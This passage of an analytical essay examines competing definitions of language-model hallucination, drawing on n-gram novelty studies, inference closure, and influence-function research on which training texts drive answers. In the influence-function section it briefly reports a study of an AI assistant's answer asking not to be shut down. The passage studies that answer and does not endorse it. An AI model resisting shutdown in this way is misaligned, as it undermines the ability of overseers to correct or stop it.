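The strict definition compares claims. People often state it more loosely, as a ban on output that is not in the training data, and whether an output counts as new then depends on how much text they compare at a time. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with a toy training set that contains only the words "hello" and "world". Suppose a model outputs "lloyd". The output is 20% new if we compare single letters, because only the y is absent from the training set. The new share rises to 50% for pairs of neighbouring letters, two thirds for runs of three letters, and 100% for runs of four.

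Researchers measure real models in the same way, using n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) studied small models, including some trained on the Wikitext-103 collection, in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* Of the two-word sequences those models produced, 2% to 3% were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human-written test text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Most sequences of five or more words were new for every model in the study.

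Merrill and colleagues later searched the 334 billion tokens of text used to train the Pythia models. They had the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt. They compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after Pythia's training data was collected.

| Length of sequence | Share absent from the training data: Pythia | Share absent from the training data: new human text |
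|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

If the unit were a ten-token sequence, 93% of Pythia's sequences would count as hallucinations, and the rate for human writers would be even higher. If the unit were a pair of tokens, more than 90% of the model's pairs would be acceptable, but so would many false statements. "Charles Dickens wrote Pride and Prejudice" is false, but every pair of neighbouring words in it is familiar. No length in between would separate errors from good answers, because new strings can express true or false claims, whether supported or invented. Many of the passages Pythia copied were software licences and standard lines of code.

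Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured both the novelty and the quality of model output. One task was to solve a practical problem with everyday objects. In solutions from a version of the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, 74% of the 6-grams were absent from the training data, compared with 78% for a larger version that had received further training to follow instructions. GPT-4o scored the quality of the solutions from 0 to 1, giving the smaller model 0.28 and the larger one 0.62. The reference solutions scored 0.91, and 80% of their 6-grams were unseen. Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, kept producing more unseen sequences, but beyond a certain point the quality fell.

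*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) takes a graded approach to the same question. It rates each word by how often it follows the longest sequence of preceding words that appears in the training data, and tests whether the expressions rarer by this measure are the ones annotators label as creative.

All of these measures compare wording, so they count a paraphrase as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and define the novelty of an output y as

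min over d in C of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))),

where C is the training data, d is a passage in it and φ gives the embedding. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the formula gives the distance from y to the nearest training passage. Because raw similarities are hard to interpret, they divide each one by the typical similarity of unseen human writing. A score of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as new human writing is, and a higher score means that it is closer.

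Davydov and colleagues tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM continued documents that people had begun, it scored about 1. Because nonsense is trivially novel, they also ran tests that included only correct answers. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems were relatively close to the training data, while correct answers to TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, were further away. This is some evidence that models give good answers that don't closely follow any one training passage.

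One of Davydov and colleagues' examples weakens that evidence. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, one version of SmolLM2 answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88. Another version answered that gum can block the digestive system and should not be swallowed, and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the answers conflict, so at least one that passed their check was wrong or misleading.

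Their measure also compares embeddings rather than claims. A solution to a mathematics problem may read like thousands of others and so score as unoriginal, even though its numbers are new and no text states its result. An embedding may also place a claim and its denial close together, because they share a subject and most of their words. These studies show that models constantly produce new wording, and suggest that some good answers are also new in meaning, but they do not measure what share of a model's claims are new, which is the figure the strict definition needs.

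### Paraphrases, sums, stories and guesses

If the definition compares claims rather than exact wording, it permits paraphrases, but it isn't always clear what counts as a paraphrase. Suppose the training data state that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and a model writes that Curie had won a Nobel Prize by 1920. This might be a looser wording of the same claim, or a new claim that follows from it. A defender of the definition who calls it a rewording has already allowed a small inference.

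Sums are a much harder case. Xu uses the example 14159 + 26535 = 40694 and notes that including every possible sum in the training data would be neither feasible nor necessary. There are roughly 10^20 ways to choose two numbers of up to ten digits, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens could hold fewer than one in six million of those sums, even if each took up only a single token. Under the strict definition, a model that can add will therefore nearly always be hallucinating when it adds two long numbers. Worse, if neither 40,694 nor 40,695 appears in the data as the answer to Xu's sum, the definition classes both as hallucinations, even though the first is correct.

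A defender of the definition can consistently say that the label records only where an answer came from, and that someone else can check whether the answer is right. But this abandons the ordinary use of "hallucination". For example, a user who hears that a calculator app hallucinates in nearly all of its long sums will not guess that every sum is correct.

The definition also wrongly counts a summary of a letter the user wrote this morning as a hallucination, because no training text contains the letter's claims. Many versions of the definition already fix this easily by adding the user's input to the set of permitted claims.

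Every definition of hallucination, not only the one based on falsehood, needs an exemption for stories that users request. If a model writes that a dragon who runs a bakery in Lisbon lit the ovens at dawn, the sentence is new, unsupported and false, but nobody is asserting it as fact. Requested fiction is therefore no more of a problem for the strict definition than for the others. It is, however, an objection to identifying new output by comparing strings, because a story with no new strings would be plagiarism.

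Both the strict definition and the support definition rightly count a correct guess at a stranger's birthday as a hallucination, but the strict definition also wrongly counts the sum as one.

### A theorem that nobody had proved

In November 2026, an OpenAI model settled a well-known open problem in mathematics. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions, and its sides are called facets. Its diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between the two corners furthest apart. A cube has 6 facets, 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter was about 5% over the limit.

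That left a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It holds that Δ(d, n), the largest diameter of any polytope with d dimensions and n facets, is always at most some polynomial in d and n (Gil Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). In 2010, Kalai had led Polymath3, an open collaboration to prove or disprove it. The conjecture mattered because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polytope. In its traditional form, the method can be fast in every case only if a short path always exists (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

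The model disproved the conjecture by constructing families of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial in the number of facets. According to Huiberts, the diameter remains that large even if each step may cross a face instead of following an edge, as long as the dimension of the face grows slowly enough. The smallest example is in dimension 10^(10^19), so nobody could have found it by listing cases.

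The proof is 57 pages long, and its central claims have been translated into code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step from the axioms. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the Lean certificates cover the refutation and the main bounds. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published the month before, describes the public collection where the company releases such proofs, many with Lean versions. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch proof but believed the result because of the certificate.

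The strict definition classifies this achievement strangely. Huiberts recalls that, before the proof, some researchers expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false. If any of the latter said so in a text that reached the training data, the claim "the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false" would not count as a hallucination, although it was only a guess at the time. The steps of the proof, which give people a reason to believe the claim, would count as hallucinations because they were new. The definition would also have allowed the opposite claim if a researcher who expected the conjecture to be true had written that down.

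The other definitions handle this case better. The theorem is true, so it is not a hallucination under the falsehood definition. It also follows from axioms and definitions that mathematicians had published long before, so it is not a hallucination under the support definition either, provided that definition accepts a long proof as an inference. Lean confirms the derivation without comparing it with any earlier text. If the model had produced an equally new proof with a gap, Lean would have rejected it, but the strict definition would treat both proofs alike.

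### The strict definition as a goal

A definition that forbids new output can be consistent and still be a bad target. OpenAI's paper points out that a model that always says "I don't know" and a model that repeats training texts both fail at density estimation, the basic task of pretraining. This task requires giving each possible text about the same probability it has in the source of the training data. A model that only repeats its training texts gives every other text a probability of zero. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that appeared. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the first new document from the source would make it infinite. New documents are the normal case, as the human writing in Merrill and colleagues' comparison shows.

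Forbidding new claims is less damaging than forbidding new strings, because the model can still vary its wording. But tomorrow's newspaper will contain new claims, and the model would have to treat all of them as impossible.

Even a perfect model would hallucinate under the strict definition. A model that matches its source exactly, a case considered in OpenAI's paper, makes no errors if the source contains none. But the training data are only a sample from the source, so the model will sometimes produce true claims that are missing from the sample. The strict definition counts these as hallucinations, so the model's hallucination rate is the probability that a claim drawn from the source is missing from the sample. A developer could reduce that rate only by collecting more data or by making the model match the source less closely.

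Collecting more data would not be enough in practice. Xu observes that a model's inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a large enough training set could in theory include them all. The calculation about ten-digit sums shows how far any real training set is from including them all.

An experiment by Merrill and colleagues, though not designed to test the definition, also shows what output looks like when it almost perfectly satisfies a rule against new strings. They had Pythia write without a prompt using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of picking tokens at random. When the search kept eight continuations, almost none of the output was new, even in sequences of 100 tokens. The model produced the same document every time, and the document included a 408-token passage from the training data.

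For some tools, however, forbidding new output is reasonable. A program that finds quotations should not invent them, and a hospital might want a system that states only doses it can trace to an approved text. Davydov and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to keep semantic novelty low in applications that need grounding and raise it in creative ones. A tool that needs grounding can reasonably refuse new questions because its users can take them elsewhere.

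Counting unsupported claims can also be useful for diagnosis, even if nobody wants the count to reach zero. In their study of differential privacy, Ramesh and colleagues had people judge whether claims in model-written encyclopedia articles were true and whether the source article supported them. Among articles with low automatic scores for accuracy, the average truth score was almost the same without privacy protection (0.18) as with it (0.17), but the average support score fell from 0.19 to 0.09. A researcher who measured only truth would have concluded that privacy training made almost no difference to those articles, although the model had taken much less from its training text.

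### Three repairs

Defenders can answer many of these objections by changing the definition. The simplest change is to compare claims instead of strings, which the strict definition, as stated here, already does. Paraphrases then don't count as hallucinations, but the sum and the steps of the Hirsch proof still do.

A more promising repair is to apply the rule only to assertions of arbitrary facts. The rule then no longer covers the dragon's bakery, which isn't asserted, or the sum and the theorem, which aren't arbitrary. It still covers birthdays, telephone numbers and dissertation titles, the cases that made the strict definition attractive.

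A definition limited to arbitrary facts covers only part of what people call hallucination. When a model miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the correct answer follows from a rule, so the mistake falls outside the definition, as does the wrong sum 40,695. Defenders would need a separate definition for errors about systematic facts. The definition also has trouble with claims that depend on arbitrary facts but aren't arbitrary in the same way. No general rule predicts that Starmer is older than a particular village mayor, but their birth dates determine whether he is. A defender who wants to allow this claim has to permit at least some inferences from what the data state.

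That leads to the remaining repair, which is to read "absent from the training data" as "not derivable from the training data". Let O again be the set of claims in the data, and let D(O) be the set of claims that follow from O by accepted inferences. On this reading, a claim c is a hallucination exactly when

c is not in D(O).

Every claim follows from itself, so D(O) includes all of O. The claims outside D(O) are therefore those that the data neither state nor back by an accepted inference, which is the support definition word for word. The repair works because it replaces the strict definition with the support definition.

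The strict definition is the special case of the support definition in which the only accepted inference is from a claim to itself, so D(O) is the same as O. Accepting more kinds of inference can add claims to D(O) but never removes any, so the number of hallucinations either falls or stays the same.

Defenders who move away from that extreme can no longer check a claim just by searching the data for it, which they could do without finding out whether the claim was true. They now have to look for a derivation, and in mathematics that is how people find out whether a claim is true. Before November 2026, anyone who wanted to know whether "the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false" was derivable from published mathematics would have had to solve the problem.

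Lucky guesses are a problem here too. Suppose an earlier model had guessed, without proof, that the conjecture was false. The claim was derivable all along, so the support definition would not count it as a hallucination, even though the model had no better basis for it than for a guess at a stranger's birthday. A definition that required the model itself to have derived the claim would count the guess as a hallucination, but an evaluator would then need to know how the model reached its answer as well as what the data contain.

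The table compares the definitions on each case, assuming the paraphrased sentence is true, neither sum is in the training data, and a long proof counts as an accepted inference.

| Output | Strict, comparing long strings | Strict, comparing claims | Support | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a training sentence | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
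| Correct new sum | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| Wrong new sum | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Story requested as fiction | Hallucination | Hallucination unless fiction is exempt | Hallucination unless fiction is exempt | Hallucination unless fiction is exempt |
| Correct guess at a stranger's birthday | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
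| Disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Hallucination | Hallucination, except perhaps the bare conclusion | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

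## Which inferences from training text count as indirect grounding

The support definition is incomplete unless it specifies which inferences are permitted. Let D be a model's training data and R a set of permitted inferences. The closure of D under R, written Cl_R(D), contains every claim that can be derived from the claims in D by any number of inferences in R. A claim has support if it belongs to this set, and the strict definition is the case in which R is empty. Two people who both require claims to be "supported by the training data" can classify the same answer differently if they accept different inferences.

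### Six steps from one date of birth

Suppose the training data state that Edith Marsh, an invented composer, was born in London on 3 March 1962. Each row of the table adds one kind of inference to those above it.

| Inference added to R | Claim that gains support | What else the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Marsh was born on 3 March 1962 | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Marsh's date of birth is 3 March 1962 | Nothing |
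| Joining two stated facts | The composer of the opera *The Glass Orchard* was born on 3 March 1962 | A text that names Marsh as the composer |
| Applying a stated rule | Marsh's star sign is Pisces | A text that gives the dates of the star signs |
| Applying a rule learned only from instances | Marsh was born on a Saturday | Many texts that pair dates with weekdays |
| Analogy through an abstract concept | Punk probably influenced Marsh's music | Histories of punk, and biographies of painters and novelists |

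The weekday example assumes that no text explains how to calculate a weekday. But the data include thousands of newspapers with the date and weekday at the top, and a careful reader could use them to work out the seven-day cycle and the effect of leap years. The claim about punk depends on the concept of formative years. The biographies trace the work of painters and novelists to what they saw and read as teenagers, but no text applies this idea to composers. Punk took off in London in 1976, when Marsh was 14, so by analogy it probably influenced her, though she may have ignored it completely.

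If the stated facts and rules are true, the inferences in the first four rows can't produce a false claim, but those in the last two can. OpenAI's inference that false claims are ungrounded therefore holds only if R is limited to stated rules.

The last two rows also behave differently when the data grow. If R contains only paraphrase, joining and stated rules, new texts never remove a claim from the closure, but they can if R includes learned rules. For example, the claim that kiwis fly loses its support once someone adds a text about kiwis. Errors also accumulate. If a rule is right 90% of the time and a reasoner applies it ten times in a row, all ten steps are right only about 35% of the time, assuming independent errors. Applying rules "as often as necessary" is therefore suitable for deduction, but uncertain inferences need a limit on the number of steps.

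Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every claim, whether it can be deduced from given axioms. An evaluator can show that training text supports a claim by finding a derivation, but can't always show that no derivation exists.

### Paraphrases and joined facts inside a model

Whether a claim belongs to Cl_R(D) depends only on the data D and the permitted inferences R. A model trained on D may still be unable to produce a claim in Cl_R(D), even when the inference is very simple.

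*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested paraphrase by training Pythia-410M, a small language model, on statements about capitals. The model gave the right capital 99.5% of the time when the prompt used the wording from training, but only 2.4% of the time when the prompt was a similar statement ending in a colon. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, scored 48.2% with the colon. The researchers then repeated the training while shifting the model's internal state towards the states that other kinds of request produce. This raised the smaller model's score with the colon to 94.3%, so the training data had been sufficient for it to answer the reworded prompt.

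Joining two facts is harder for models if they can't write down the intermediate step. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their written reasoning turned off. They answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions correctly from memory, although they knew every fact involved. With chains of four or more facts, they answered at most 12% correctly. When the prompt supplied the facts, they got at least 94% right for chains of up to three. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that this ability develops late in training. Only its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a two-step question about birth years. Every model answered the one-step version correctly at least 99% of the time.

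One explanation comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They invented a world of entities with random relations between them and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and some two-fact chains. The model learned to complete new chains, but only if the second fact came from the group used in the training chains. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance however long the training lasted. The lower layers identified the entity that links the two facts (Marsh, in the question about the opera). The upper layers had to look up the second fact, but they had learned from single facts only to pass a finished answer to the output. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers ran the model through the same layers twice.

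Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, set a harder test, in which the linking entity appeared in no two-fact training example. A standard transformer and two existing designs that reuse layers answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen's own design passes the linking entity into the second round as if it were an input word. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the design improved and then got worse.

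These failures don't show that the joined claims lack support. A model that writes "Marsh composed *The Glass Orchard*" before giving her date of birth only has to recall one fact at a time. If it instead answers "I don't know", it has failed to use its evidence but has not hallucinated.

### Rules and facts that no text states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models can draw conclusions from scattered instances. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with names such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed much about which place was meant. The researchers then asked the model which country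 City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model consistently did better than a baseline that compared its answers with those it gave about the other places.

Identifying City 50337 as Paris is a good example of indirect grounding. On a globe, exact distances from three known cities leave only one possible location, unless the three lie on one great circle. The researchers added some error to the distances, so the statements locate the city only approximately, and a reasoner also has to know where Paris is. The support therefore comes from both fine-tuning and pretraining.

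In other tasks, the model learned how biased a coin was from individual flips, and wrote the code of a hidden function after training on its inputs and outputs. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in the prompt and did not allow written reasoning, the model essentially failed on the cities and coins. They concluded that it had probably inferred the hidden facts during training, not by recalling examples when questioned. The ability was unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions.

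Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler mechanism in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated several of these tasks with Gemma 3 12B and found that fine-tuning often did little more than add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. On the city and function tasks, training such a vector directly worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. For a model trained to choose cautious options, the vector pointed towards "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had the relevant concept and that training steered the model towards it.

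If they are right, the model may have picked Paris from places it already knew instead of calculating a location. Its conclusion would still be supported, just as a detective who picks the culprit from a list of suspects can still have good evidence. But choosing this way may limit which supported conclusions a model can reach. Distances could identify a point in the middle of the Atlantic equally well, but that point has no familiar concept attached to it. The training method also affected the results, even though the evidence for each conclusion was the same. When Wang and colleagues adjusted all the layers, the model barely succeeded on the cities and functions, while adjusting a single well-chosen layer worked better.

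### When training texts contradict each other

If R contains all of classical logic, a contradiction in the data supports every claim, as the conflicting texts about Obama's birthplace showed. Suppose one website states that Marsh was born in 1962 and another states that she was not. From the first statement, it follows that she was born in 1962 or the Moon is made of cheese, since an "or" statement needs only one true part. The second statement rules out the first part, so it follows that the Moon is made of cheese.

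One repair is to choose a weaker R, such as the paraconsistent logic van Deemter proposes. The argument about the Moon needs a step that adds an arbitrary claim after "or". An evaluator who permits only paraphrase and joining facts excludes that step, so both answers about Marsh's birth count as supported but no claim about cheese does. Accepting both answers is also the weakness of Bang and colleagues' any-part rule.

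Another repair is to record the source of each claim. "The first website gives 1962" and "the second website gives 1963" are consistent. But the closure then contains only claims about what websites published, so R needs a further rule for when to accept those published claims as true.

A more cautious approach divides the data into the largest possible sets of claims that don't contradict each other, and accepts only what follows from each of them. If one set gives 3 March 1962 and another 3 March 1963, Marsh's birthday and star sign are still supported, but the claim that she was born on a Saturday is not, because 3 March 1963 was a Sunday. This works well for two careful biographies, but a single crank website can remove the support for almost any claim. The approach is also impractical at scale, since 30 unrelated contradictions produce more than a billion sets to check.

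Weighing sources by their reliability, as the normative version of the definition requires, avoids both problems. A birth certificate outweighs a fan page, so 1962 can keep its support despite the other website. Support then becomes a matter of degree, and the evaluator has to choose a threshold. However, claims that each meet the threshold can combine into one that is false. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If the threshold is 99%, the claim that a ticket will lose has support for every ticket, but together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is false. An R that uses a threshold must therefore check the probability of the combined claim as well as its parts.

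### Many rules fit the same instances

Learned rules cause a different problem, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of instances. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) gives the standard example. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second rule implies that any emerald no one examines before that date is blue.

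Calendars provide a real example. The dates in modern newspapers fit both a rule that the present calendar applies to all dates and a rule that it applies only from September 1752. The second rule is correct for Britain, which changed calendars that year and went straight from Wednesday 2 September to Thursday 14 September. A model that learned the simpler first rule would get Marsh's weekday right but give the wrong weekday for a British letter from 1700.

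Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, showed in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner can't solve this by considering every rule impartially. Suppose the data leave open whether each of n dates was a Saturday, and the learner allows every combination of answers. Then 2^n rules fit the data, and for any one of those dates, exactly half of these rules make it a Saturday. Reading more newspapers settles the dates they cover, but the remaining rules still split evenly on every other date. To go beyond its instances, a learner needs what Mitchell called a bias, a reason to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well.

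R therefore has to include a preference among rules as well as permission to learn them. The obvious preference is for simpler rules, but how simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. In a language that had words for "grue" and its opposite but none for "green", the rule that emeralds are green would be more complicated than the rule that they are grue.

Language models are biased towards some inferences over others. The bias towards shared patterns that Huang and colleagues found would lead a model to infer Raul's programming language from his city as readily as it infers his spoken language. The complexity and diversity of the training data can also influence whether a model learns shortcuts or systematic rules, according to work by Qin and colleagues cited in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026). Examples in the prompt can have some effect too. *Do Language Models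 Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models eight worked examples of finding a hypothesis that explains a set of observations. Examples as complex as the test problems improved the models' hypotheses on harder problems, but simpler examples made no significant difference.

A model's preferences may also differ from its developer's. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century bird names. The model then behaved in general as if it came from that century. The training examples fitted a narrow rule about bird names and a broad rule about the period equally well. If such a model described the telegraph as a new invention, the fine-tuning examples alone could not show that it had chosen the wrong rule, but its pretraining data contain overwhelming evidence that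 the 19th century is over. An inductive inference therefore needs to take all the data into account, not only the instances that suggested the rule.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

To find out which texts a model actually relies on, researchers often use influence functions. These estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its training data contained one more or one fewer copy of a document, without the expense of retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a document z on a measured behaviour f as

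I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

θ is the model's weights and L is its loss on the document z. The behaviour f could be the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so learning from z moves the weights roughly the opposite way. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the answer becomes more probable. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A document gets a high score if learning from it would make the answer more probable.

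Grosse and colleagues applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test used an answer in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. The most influential texts for a model with 810 million parameters only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, while those for the largest model shared its theme. One was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew, and another described a man close to death in a desert. This suggests that large models can connect texts through abstract concepts, as the analogy about Marsh and punk does.

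However, influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training text had a significant effect only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. A sentence that begins with Marsh's name and ends with her date of birth is equally good evidence for the answers to "When was Marsh born?" and "Who was born on 3 March 1962?", but it should help a model answer the first question and do little for the second.

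In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the answer to one of the steps, but those documents did not rank among the top 500.

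The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or code for slopes on 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and on all 20 with the larger one. Using such a formula means applying a stated rule. For arithmetic, many of the influential documents did similar sums with other numbers, which is closer to learning a rule from instances. A document that was influential for one mathematics question also tended to be influential for others of the same type, but this was rarely true of factual questions.

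Ruis and colleagues searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might have relied on answers in rare documents outside that sample. They consider this unlikely, partly because the method documents were so clearly relevant, and because it would be odd for a model to rely on rare texts for simple subtraction. Their argument is convincing for these questions, but they tested only three kinds of simple mathematics.

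### Influence and support can come apart

A document influences an output if it helped cause it, but it supports a claim only if it is evidence for that claim. The scene with Hal may have made the assistant more likely to say it enjoyed living. But the scene is fiction about a different machine, so it is no evidence that the assistant enjoys anything.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the training passages that best supported a fact were often not the ones that most affected the model's answer. They searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters for passages related to 5,415 facts. An ordinary keyword search returned a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for their method of estimating influence. They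 then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. Passages from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for those from the keyword search.

Some influential passages only weakly supported the model's answer. The model answered "Dutch" when asked for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, and the most influential passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages gave almost no support. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a California political scientist whose first name was also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes guesses from associations between names and nationalities. They also found that influence and support agreed more closely in larger models and after longer training.

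*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested the method by training a small model on Wikipedia, deleting the sentences that supported the facts it had learned, and training it again. The deletions covered every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and for less common names also sentences that named only one. Accuracy on facts with enough coverage fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, because the new model lost 261 facts but gained others. For instance, with "Warsaw" gone, "Prague" could become the model's top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

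Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at facts that the original model knew and the retrained one did not. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 66% contained only one of the fact's two names and 19% contained both. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France can make "Paris" a more likely answer without supporting the claim that Paris is the capital of France.

Deleting sentences can also leave support for a fact in the training data. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed every Persian sentence that named both parts of a fact, but the model still gave many of the right answers in Persian. Accuracy fell when they removed all Persian mentions of the fact's subject, and hardly changed when they removed a similar amount of other text. A biography may name Marsh in its first sentence and her opera in its fifth,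 so anyone checking for support has to read more than one sentence at a time.

Grammar provides clearer evidence that models use indirect support. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "adults" and "themselves". For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and used influence functions to choose 60,000 others. Retraining without those 60,000 lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than retraining without a similar random group. The chosen sentences also partly matched the structure of the pattern several times as often as random ones did. Both results are what one would expect if a model learned a rule from related instances. However, the study tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, which is different from making a claim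 about the world.

A low influence score doesn't prove that a document had no effect. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join, so they knew which documents had taught each rule. No standard gradient-based method recovered more than 32% of those documents. On a simpler task, one method found about 90% of the source documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Yu and colleagues improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points, mainly by changing the loss and scoring only the most relevant tokens in each document. Redundancy also makes the effect of a single document hard to define. If 100 encyclopedias give the capital of Poland, removing any one from the training data changes almost nothing, although each supports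 the claim.

### Testing a learned rule

A support definition that accepts learned rules needs a way to reject bad ones. A natural criterion is that the rule gives correct answers on held-out cases, which nobody used to find it. A developer could hold out a tenth of the newspapers, learn the weekday rule from the rest and test it on the held-out ones. If a rule gets all of n randomly chosen held-out cases right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 dates.

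The claim should also be no stronger than the rule's track record justifies, and the training data should not contain better evidence against the claim. The table applies these criteria to several earlier examples.

| Claim | How the rule performs on similar cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh was born on a Saturday | Correct for modern dates | Supported |
| The weekday of a British letter from 1700, by the modern calendar | Wrong before September 1752 | Not supported |
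| Kiwis fly | Correct for nearly all bird species | "Probably" is justified, unless the data describe kiwis |
| A stranger's birthday is 3 March | Correct about once in 365 guesses | Not supported |
| Raul codes in Java because he lives in Paris | Perfect in the invented data, poor among real Parisians | Depends on which people count as similar |

Raul's case shows that the criterion can't be applied until someone chooses a population. Held-out tests can't settle this choice. They also can't establish whether all emeralds are green or all emeralds are grue, because every emerald available for testing fits both rules.

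Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows the same difficulty with real measurements. The cities in the model's training data were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden places. For new cities that were also at least that far away, the model's distance estimates were off by an average of 283 kilometres. Its estimates for closer cities were worse, so a test limited to distant cities would have exaggerated how well it had learned the geography.

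Searching through many rules can also produce false successes. If someone tries 1,000 worthless yes-or-no rules on ten held-out cases, about one will get all ten right by chance. Testing the surviving rule on fresh cases solves this, unless they share an error with the old ones, as they may when both come from the same websites. A rule learned from a medical myth could pass every test drawn from texts that repeat the myth.

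Even when a rule is well tested, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A model that picked a weekday at random would be right about Marsh one time in seven. To find out whether a model that answers "Saturday" was guessing, a developer could change her date of birth in the training data to 4 March 1962 and retrain the model. If the model had worked out the weekday from the date, its answer should change to "Sunday".

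## Whether a model that produces new statements must produce false ones

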